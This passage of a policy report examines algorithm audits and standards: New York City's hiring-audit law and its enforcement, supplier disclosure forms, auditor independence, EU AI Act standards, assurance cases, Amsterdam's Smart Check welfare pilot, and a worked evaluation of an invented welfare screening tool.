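The law requires an audit before a tool is used, but a new tool has no record of past decisions to audit. The law's rules let auditors use other employers' data, or "test data" if there are too few real cases. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and in others the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Audits based on either kind of test data provide no information about the tool. Data pooled from several employers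 are better, but employers set different cut-offs, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

Some reports also contained basic errors. The law makes the most selected group the denominator of the impact ratio, so no ratio can be higher than 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. The usual cause was disagreement about which groups could serve as the denominator. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which made it harder to see whether a tool had improved.

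Even auditors who tried to be thorough had trouble. An employer hires the auditor, but a software supplier usually holds the model and much of the data. Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get data from either. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the law does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

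### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per day for each violation. It has relied on complaints to find violations, although rejected candidates seldom know whether a covered tool was involved.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged this enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's general helpline, and 75% never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the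 law.

The department had not consulted the city's own technology office about possible violations, even though few of the department's staff were likely to know how to read these audits. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including routing complaints properly and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

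Public agencies have a similar problem with their own software, because an auditor cannot examine a tool that nobody has reported. A later state audit, covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

Local Law 144 produced new public evidence, and its weaknesses are known largely because the audits are public. Other governments can avoid several of these weaknesses by defining covered tools by what the tools do instead of how employers say they use them, requiring audits to use real data from the employer concerned, and keeping all reports in one public archive. A law that also set a minimum result would give employers a reason to fix a biased tool, but it would give auditors and their clients a stronger reason to find favourable numbers.

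### What suppliers tell public buyers

Most public buyers never see an audit and depend on what the supplier tells them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form used by the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. The form has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about their system, its training data and its performance. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale, and the team interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public agencies.

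Suppliers were best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score for training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. Other suppliers reported a number without its source, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had tested its product on a public dataset. The scores measure only how much a supplier disclosed, so even a full answer could be false.

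The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, which suppliers treat as advertising, though they worry that competitors and lawyers will also read the forms. Agencies want the forms to help them judge quality and risk, but the coalition's own review mainly checks that the forms are complete.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. In one case, a supplier gave franker answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The city should therefore follow up on uninformative answers before signing a contract. If the supplier says its tool is "highly accurate", the city can ask how many serious errors the test contained, who labelled them and how many the tool found.

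### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to be lenient. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve. They say an audit firm that adopts stricter independence rules than Local Law 144 requires puts its own business at risk. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

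Defenders of private auditing reply that investors find financial audits useful even though the audited companies pay for them. But financial auditors work under professional standards and legal liability, and an oversight body can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want similar safeguards for AI: auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to a company they had audited, and answer to a body that audits the auditors. They do not think these safeguards are enough where the stakes are highest, and from level 3 upwards they require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

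For the welfare tool, the city council should choose and pay the auditor, because a supplier could drop one who was too strict. The department that wants the tool should not manage the audit contract either, since an official who has promised savings may want the tool to pass as much as the supplier does. The council could also ask a public audit office to do the work, if one has the power and the staff.

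Many of the people who write about auditing have a stake in it. Everyone who developed the criterion audit works for BABL AI, a company that sells audits under Local Law 144 and produced 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. Koshiyama and Kazim, who helped develop the seven access levels, founded Holistic AI, which produced 20%. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software from their own audit firm, Eticas. Several of the people who developed the assurance levels work for organisations that evaluate AI models.

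These interests do not make the proposals wrong, and people who have carried out audits know things that outsiders do not. Lam and colleagues disclose their interest and criticise the law that brings them business. But such authors' claims that the world needs more audits deserve more caution than their descriptions of how audits go wrong. Gerchick has a different allegiance because she works for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights campaign group. She and her colleagues published their data and code, so a sceptic can check their figures.

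### Competence, publication and false assurance

Nobody needs a licence to call themselves an algorithm auditor. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or related to such audits. They warn that without common standards, a claim that a system has been audited is hard to verify and may make harm worse. Lam and colleagues want formal training and accreditation, and acknowledge that auditors now learn mostly on the job.

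Accreditation takes years to establish and could favour large firms experienced with the paperwork. In the meantime, the city can test competence directly by giving candidates for the contract a short test report with several planted faults, such as households that appear in both the training and test files, and seeing who finds them. An audit of the welfare tool also needs someone who knows benefit law, because a statistician might not notice that a label misapplies the rules on irregular earnings.

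Suppliers object that publishing an audit reveals trade secrets and helps people to game the system. But *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), an audit of a tool used on students, points out that unpublished reports prevent the public from learning what a good audit looks like. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator. Experience with the GovAI form supports this, since suppliers had reason to be guarded when anyone could read their answers. The city could demand complete evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish the criteria, the results for each one and the auditor's reasons.

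The most serious objection to audits is that a weak one may be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise have been careful. One report under Local Law 144 used only test data but displayed every result in green. Critics call this "audit-washing". Without audits, the public would have only the supplier's own claims, which are usually weaker evidence, so a better remedy is for auditors to state the limits of each opinion. An opinion on the welfare tool might read: "Version 3 flagged 120 of the 200 serious errors in a random sample that the city drew and we tested. We did not examine what caseworkers do with a flag. This opinion lapses if the city changes the model, the cut-off or the benefit rules."

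## Standards that turn the criteria into requirements

Auditors can compare their opinions only if they work from the same written requirements, which standards bodies try to provide. Internationally, ISO and the electrical standards body IEC share a committee on AI. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the European Commission later asked them for standards to support the AI Act. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists 44 standards published and 48 in development by the international committee as of July 2026, and 18 published and 35 in development by JTC 21.

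A standard can define terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for AI, or set a procedure, such as how to plan and record a test. It can also define a measure, so that suppliers who report it calculate it the same way. Some standards also set a threshold, but to do this a committee has to know what the product is for, and most AI standards are meant to cover every industry.

### Standards for companies and standards for products

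ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, sets requirements for an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which the organisation controls its work on AI. A certificate is evidence of how the organisation is run, but it does not show that any particular system is accurate.

Suppose a change in the benefit rules cut the welfare tool's sensitivity from 60% to 30%. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 would check that the supplier had a process for detecting and handling such problems and that staff followed it, so the supplier could keep its certificate while selling a tool that missed 70% of serious errors. The city should also read the certificate's scope, because a company can certify one office or product line and leave out the team that built the tool.

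ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It partly addresses the complaint that anyone can call themselves an algorithm auditor, but it doesn't cover people who test AI systems directly.

The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it explained that the standard and the Act have different objectives and understand risk differently. ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which could include the supplier's objective of keeping its customers. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A needless investigation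 might therefore be a small risk under the ISO definition if no applicant ever complains about it, even though it is still a harm under the Act's.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. It is closer to the Act's purpose but still applies to organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers how organisations providing AI systems in any sector define, implement and maintain quality management.

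### Which criteria have standards

The table lists the main standards for each criterion, with their status as given in the Luxembourg sheet. "TS" marks a technical specification, which is less formal than a full standard, and "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Criterion | Published | In development | What the city must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | EN 18286 (quality management under the AI Act) | prEN 18229-1, 18229-2 and 18229-3 (logging, transparency and human oversight); prEN 18285 (conformity assessment) | Whether the law authorises this use |
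| Accuracy | ISO/IEC 5259 series (data quality) | ISO/IEC 4213 (performance measures); ISO/IEC 42119 series (testing); prEN 18284 (datasets) | Whether the label is right, and what score is enough |
| Reliability | ISO/IEC 24029 series (robustness of neural networks) | prEN 18282 (cybersecurity); ISO/IEC TS 22440 series (functional safety) | How often the system may fail |
| Fairness | ISO/IEC TS 12791 (treating unwanted bias) | prEN 18283 (managing bias) | Which rates should be equal, and how nearly |
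| Value | None | None | Whether the system improves on current practice |
| Several criteria | ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 (management systems and their auditors) | prEN 18228 (risk management); new edition of ISO/IEC 25059 (quality model) | How to weigh one criterion against another |

A standard's title often shows a limit on its use. The 24029 series covers neural networks, so it would help little if the welfare tool were a set of decision trees. TS 12791 covers bias in classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers), so it would suit the tool's flags but not the summaries that a language model writes for caseworkers. Two of the international drafts are closer to that task: ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of language systems, and ISO/IEC 25590, on the quality of generated output.

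Value is the clearest gap in the standards. The nearest match is the part of ISO/IEC 25059 on quality in use, but caseworkers could find the tool effective and pleasant to use even if they caught fewer errors with it than without it. A standards committee can't know how many errors a particular city's caseworkers already catch, but it could require every test report to name a comparator and give the comparator's results on the same cases. The supplier would then have to report the caseworkers' 50% sensitivity beside the tool's 60%.

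### Presumption of conformity

European standards can have a legal effect that international ones lack. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, authorities treat a system that follows it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard is voluntary, but a supplier that uses another method has to show that the method satisfies the law.

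The presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. A supplier that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the requirements on quality management, but not those on the accuracy of its tool.

The standard's legal effect also begins only when the Official Journal cites it. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that the Official Journal cited it on 14 October. The October date explains why the European Parliament's timeline puts publication in that month, although CEN-CENELEC had announced publication in July. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a release from the UK's national standards body dated 23 July, advertised a presumption of conformity almost twelve weeks too early. A buyer who sees such a claim can check the Official Journal for the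 citation.

Before citing a standard, the Commission assesses it with a checklist. The requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible. Requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. EN 18286 is an exception to this last rule because the law itself requires suppliers to organise their work in a certain way.

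If a cited standard turns out to be inadequate, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and asked for the standards by April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and a second one in August 2025. JTC 21 is now writing a guide to how the standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the guide will contain no requirements and will not give a presumption of conformity.

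In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft standard if the earlier public enquiry had a positive result, in order to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry must wait for the next version. If a statistician reported a faulty test during the enquiry, the standard could therefore be published with the test unchanged, and suppliers could rely on that standard until the next version if the Commission cited it.

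The European Parliament and Council postponed most rules for high-risk systems because the standards and national arrangements were late. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the 2026 regulation, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The new dates are still tight. The enquiry on EN 18286 was due to begin within weeks of the October 2025 decision, and the citation came about a year after the decision. If another standard took as long, its enquiry would have to start by about the end of 2026 for it to be cited before December 2027. One standard is weak evidence about the rest, and an organisational standard like EN 18286 may be easier to agree on than one about bias.

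The Commission could write its own technical rules, known as common specifications. In February 2026 it was not planning to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. As of October 2026, it had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

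Under a transitional rule, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. A supplier could therefore sell the welfare tool to one city in November 2027 and the same model to others the following year without meeting the new requirements. A city that wants the Act's protections sooner has to put them in its contract.

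### The missing standard on accuracy and robustness

The latest European list does not appear to include the requirements most relevant to the tool's performance, those on accuracy and robustness. An earlier sheet from Portail Qualité listed them as the second part of prEN 18229, after a first part on logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026 the draft had three parts, one for each of those three subjects.

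JTC 21 may still be working on accuracy and robustness. The Commission's request still covers Article 15 of the Act, which contains both requirements, and the July sheet names only about half of the committee's 35 drafts. The sheet includes a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, but nothing equivalent for a tool that scores application forms. Anyone drafting a contract also needs to account for the renumbering, because "prEN 18229-2" used to refer to accuracy and robustness and now refers to transparency.

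### NIST's voluntary framework

American suppliers have no equivalent of the European presumption, because the US has no general federal law on AI that a standard could support. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. It groups the work into four functions. For the welfare tool, "govern" would mean deciding who is responsible for it, and "map" would mean recording its intended use and whom it affects. The city would choose and apply its tests under "measure", then decide under "manage" whether the remaining risks were acceptable. The framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept, so two cities could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

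Voluntary guidance can later gain legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own internal review and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Like a management standard, the law rewards a company for having a good process.

NIST is also trying to speed up work on testing. Under a project that began in 2025, it writes "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comments and then hands to private standards organisations. In July 2025 it released an outline of one for a general standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A shared vocabulary would be useful, but a general standard would still leave each industry to work out which tests its own systems need.

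### A checklist for health care

In health care, the Coalition for Health AI, an American group that includes hospitals and technology companies, published a draft assurance guide with reporting checklists in June 2024. The guide arranges its questions under five principles: usefulness, usability and efficacy; fairness; safety and reliability; transparency; and security and privacy. It covers six stages: defining the problem, designing the system, building it, assessing it, piloting it, and deploying it more widely with monitoring.

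The order of the stages matters. A hospital that wanted a sepsis alert would consider the clinical problem and what staff could do about it before discussing a model. If nurses already recognised most cases in time, the project could stop there. At the assessment stage, the hospital would look for evidence that the model worked across different groups of its own patients. The pilot would then show whether alerts arrived early enough to change treatment.

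The first of the scheme's five principles is usefulness, the criterion for which the international and European committees have not written a standard. The scheme covers legality less well, since privacy is only part of legality.

A completed checklist shows that someone has supplied evidence, but a reader still has to judge how good the evidence is. A hospital could truthfully report that a model caught 75% of sepsis cases in a local test, but this would be weak evidence if the test included only 20 cases. A checklist would be more useful if it required the number of cases beside every percentage.

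In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. Its seven elements include governance, staff training, monitoring and the reporting of safety problems. The guidance is mostly a standard for running a hospital, so it should complement the checklists rather than replace them. The coalition had also planned a network of laboratories to test health AI. In 2024 Republican members of Congress warned of conflicts of interest, a familiar objection in auditing, because the coalition's members include companies that sell such products.

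### Who sits on the European committee

Campaigners have made a similar complaint about JTC 21. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, describes the standard-setting bodies as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. According to the report's figures, as given by Euronews (2025), 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55% together, while 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

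The Commission cites a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. It found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission's and campaigners' figures conflict less than they seem to, because a majority that combines four categories could include a very small share from civil society. The campaigners might also have counted some of the independent experts as consultants.

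Outsiders cannot determine who employs the experts on the committee, because its online platform records only which national standards body appointed each one. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

Head counts are a crude guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment standards. The European consumer association has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness task group. The EU helps pay for such groups to take part. Their average annual grants, which cover all their standards work, range from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses. These groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of attending. A large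 company can more easily keep an engineer on a draft for three years, and someone who attends every meeting probably has more say over the wording than someone who attends a few.

The Commission argues that industry should have a central role in writing standards because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to involve engineers, but it does not explain why the public should be unable to find out who employs them.

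Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in March 2024 it ruled that the public interest requires their disclosure. The Commission replied that disclosure is required only after the Official Journal cites a standard, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), notes that the court has not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of minutes and lists of participants.

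Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, and that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her decision does not give the public a right to see the minutes.

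### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights

Another objection is that standards committees should not make some of these choices at all, and more openness would not answer it. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including such rights in a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge, and that the standards would have to address it properly.

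One defence of the system is that legislators have already decided which rights people have, and committees only translate them into technical terms. This is convincing for logging, because engineers can specify which events a system must record without deciding what is just. It is less convincing for bias. The welfare tool would nearly meet a standard requiring equal precision for both groups, but fall far short of one requiring equal false-positive rates. If meeting the standard created a presumption of conformity, the committee's choice of measure would carry legal weight across the EU.

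Without a standard on bias, each supplier would make the choice alone, with less scrutiny than a committee receives. The standard should specify how to calculate each measure, which measures every supplier must report and how to show their uncertainty. Legislators, courts and accountable public bodies should decide which differences are acceptable. The city council could then compare two suppliers' figures without accepting either supplier's idea of fairness.

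### Whether standards should contain pass marks

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, while the Commission wants standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices. If a standard let suppliers choose their own accuracy thresholds, they could set them just below their systems' results. A fixed threshold would prevent this, but it could also reject good systems and approve bad ones.

If a standard required welfare tools to have a precision of at least 30%, the city's tool would fail with 24%, even though the caseworkers it would assist manage only 20%. In a city where 10% of applications contained serious errors, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, would have a precision of 40% and pass, only because such errors were more common there. A minimum sensitivity has another weakness, since a supplier could meet it by lowering the cut-off and flagging more people.

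IEC 61508, a standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, defines four levels of reliability. A hazard analysis determines which level a system needs, based on what a failure would do. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 to 1 million hours of operation, and the highest allows one in 100 million to 1 billion.

A standard for tools that select people for investigation could work in a similar way. It could make the test rigorous by requiring files the supplier has never seen, labels from independent reviewers and a stated level of confidence. It could also require the tool to beat current practice on the same files, so that every city has a demanding pass mark, but one based on its own current performance. The public body that uses the tool would set any stricter threshold and publish it before the test.

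## Deciding whether to deploy

The results of the five checks are a list of statutes, a percentage, a count of failures, a gap between groups and a number of extra errors found, so they can't simply be added up. To combine them, a council voting on the welfare tool can set a minimum for every criterion, calculate a weighted score, or ask for a structured argument known as an assurance case.

### Weighted scores and minimum thresholds

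Suppose the city marks each criterion out of 100, gives all five equal weight and requires an average of 70. A tool with no legal basis that gets 0 for legality and 90 for everything else averages 72 and passes. A lawful tool with 10 for fairness and 90 for the rest also passes, with an average of 74. Giving legality half the total weight would stop the first tool, but a lawful tool could then pass with only 40 on each of the other criteria. A weighted score always lets a high mark on one criterion make up for a low mark on another, but finding more errors cannot give the city a legal power it lacks. Scores are more useful for ranking tools that have already met a minimum on every criterion.

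Minimum thresholds rule out such trades, but they don't account for what happens if the city rejects the tool. Suppose the council will accept a gap of at most five percentage points between the two groups' false-positive rates. If the caseworkers needlessly investigate 700 people in group A and 300 in group B, their gap is about seven points. A tool with a gap of six points that found 50 more errors than the caseworkers would fail. The city would then keep relying on the caseworkers, who have a larger gap, find fewer errors and never had to meet the threshold.

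Good systems also sometimes fail strict minimums by chance. A tool that finds 60% of serious errors on average would pass a test containing 200 of them about 80% of the time. If a tool that deserved to pass had an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it would pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Larger samples reduce this problem. The city can also allow a third verdict, "unknown", when the confidence interval includes the threshold.

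A sensible rule would require the tool to meet the thresholds for legality and the most dangerous failures without exception, even for a pilot. On the other criteria, a tool could be piloted if it has not clearly failed and appears at least as good as current practice. Permanent adoption would require it to meet every threshold. The council should write this rule down before the tests, because afterwards it could call any failure an exception.

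### How an assurance case works

Engineers developed assurance cases to justify claims about safety. Dstl describes them as a logical structure for organising evidence about both the finished product and the way its makers developed it. Building one takes four steps:

1. **Claim.** State the property, the system, the use and the setting.
2. **Argument.** Break the claim into smaller ones and explain why they would together establish it.
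3. **Evidence.** Attach a test result or document to each smaller claim.
4. **Doubts.** Record what could make a claim false despite the evidence. Then investigate the doubt, narrow the claim, or accept the risk and give a reason.

Measurement can directly test a claim that a train stops within 900 metres, but before anyone can test a claim that a tool is fair, someone must decide what fairness requires. Burr and Leslie extend the method to claims like the second in *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which addresses how ethical principles can guide practical decisions. They recommend developing the case in phases and reflecting along the way. A team that starts writing only after it has built the system will be tempted to defend choices it can no longer easily change.

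The city might claim that using version 3 of the welfare tool to choose which new applications a caseworker investigates does not unjustifiably burden any group.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The city compared the groups most at risk | Minutes of a meeting with claimants and advisers | Some groups, such as disabled women in group B, are too small to measure |
| Sound applicants in each group face a similar risk of investigation | A gap of 11 points, against a limit of five | Biased labels may distort the gap |
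| Five points is an acceptable limit | The council's vote and its written reasons | The people who bear the burden may have had little say |
| A needless investigation does little lasting harm | Records showing that payments continued | Payment records do not measure anxiety |

The case fails at the second row, where the council can see that the evidence contradicts the claim. The third row would be unusual in a safety case about brakes because it relies on a judgement. No test can show that five points is acceptable, so the evidence is a record of who decided that it is and why, and a reader can disagree with their decision.

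An assurance case can also become an exercise in persuasion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. The city should therefore ask someone with no stake in the tool to write the column of doubts.

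### The design of Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had much of the material for an assurance case when it tried out Smart Check, a tool for screening welfare applications. The city began designing it in 2019, when caseworkers chose which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations.

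The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how each input affects the score, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Its inputs included applicants' assets and previous benefits but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the tool in the Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after a flag: one employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

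The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, points out that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% of all applications deserved investigation and nothing else differed from the training data, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The cut-off was therefore likely to flag too many applications.

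### Bias tests and the correction

Amsterdam had to choose a measure of fairness. The figures for its original model show how much depended on this choice.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.0% | 34.6% | 1.5 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% | 1.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applicants | 43.9% | 25.9% | 1.7 |
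| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% | 0.8 |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But this measure can understate the risk to sound applicants in a group whose applications contain more errors, because that group has fewer sound applicants for the tool to flag wrongly. The ratio was 1.3 on this measure and 1.7 on the false-positive rate in the third row.

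Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they tended to err against women and Dutch nationals instead.

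The data scientists then reweighted the training data so that non-Western nationality was less closely associated with errors. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining applications, they did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests showed the model to be 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the correction covered only nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that it widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

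### The live pilot and two accounts of its results

During the pilot in mid-2023 (sources differ on the exact months), the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased and the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The bias also reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

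The city's account is more favourable. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an article on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive.

The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about one percentage point against men to five against women. If the model wrongly flagged a larger share of people, the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of bias.

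The accounts of performance are harder to reconcile, partly because the pilot had no clear baseline. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the register, an employee checked the label the model had assigned, which would not show what caseworkers would have chosen on their own.

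Lighthouse Reports' figures also have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. The journalists saw no sign that the city had altered any figures.

### Why the city stopped, and who disagreed

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot, saying the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. By then the project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

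Critics had objected long before the pilot. The city's Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their representatives, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment should stop because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council considered the checks disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect subgroups such as migrant women. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop because it had not shown the tool was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

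The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, objected that stopping would mean returning to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans.

Stopping was reasonable on the evidence. The city had not clearly shown that the tool was better than its caseworkers, and a live pilot exposes real applicants to the consequences. But certainty is a poor threshold, because neither a model nor a caseworker could ever meet it. If the city had set a limit on the gap between groups and a sample size large enough to test it, it would have known what de Koning's 12 months needed to show. Chen's objection is also a good reason to improve the caseworkers' process. Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen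 van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, promised a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias played a role.

The Dutch debate over risk profiling is unresolved. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, accept risk profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and in combination with random samples. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that the human rights group wants governments to stop using such algorithms now, followed by a legal ban. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) reports that the Dutch standards body NEN published a guideline that year to help public bodies judge whether their profiling algorithms are fair.

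### The welfare tool's results

Suppose the invented city has now completed its tests of version 3.

| Criterion | Measure | Threshold | Result | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Legal basis for each step and data field; fictional files decided correctly | All | All provisions found; 40 of 40 files correct | High for the situations the lawyers wrote | Pass |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity in a random sample | Above 50% | 120 of 200 errors (60%) | 95% interval: 53% to 67% | Pass |
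| Reliability | Payments frozen without a caseworker's decision | Below 1 in 1,000 | None in 3,000 different files | 95% upper bound: just under 1 in 1,000 | Pass |
| Fairness | Gap in false-positive rates between groups | At most 5 points | 11 points | 95% interval: 8 to 14 points | Fail |
| Value | Extra errors found compared with caseworkers, in the same number of investigations | More than zero | 50 a year | 95% interval: 26 to 74 | Pass, but only in silent running |

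The council should refuse version 3 because the whole interval for its fairness gap is above the limit, and the gap is larger than the caseworkers' gap of seven points. The supplier can then look for a version that spreads its mistakes more evenly.

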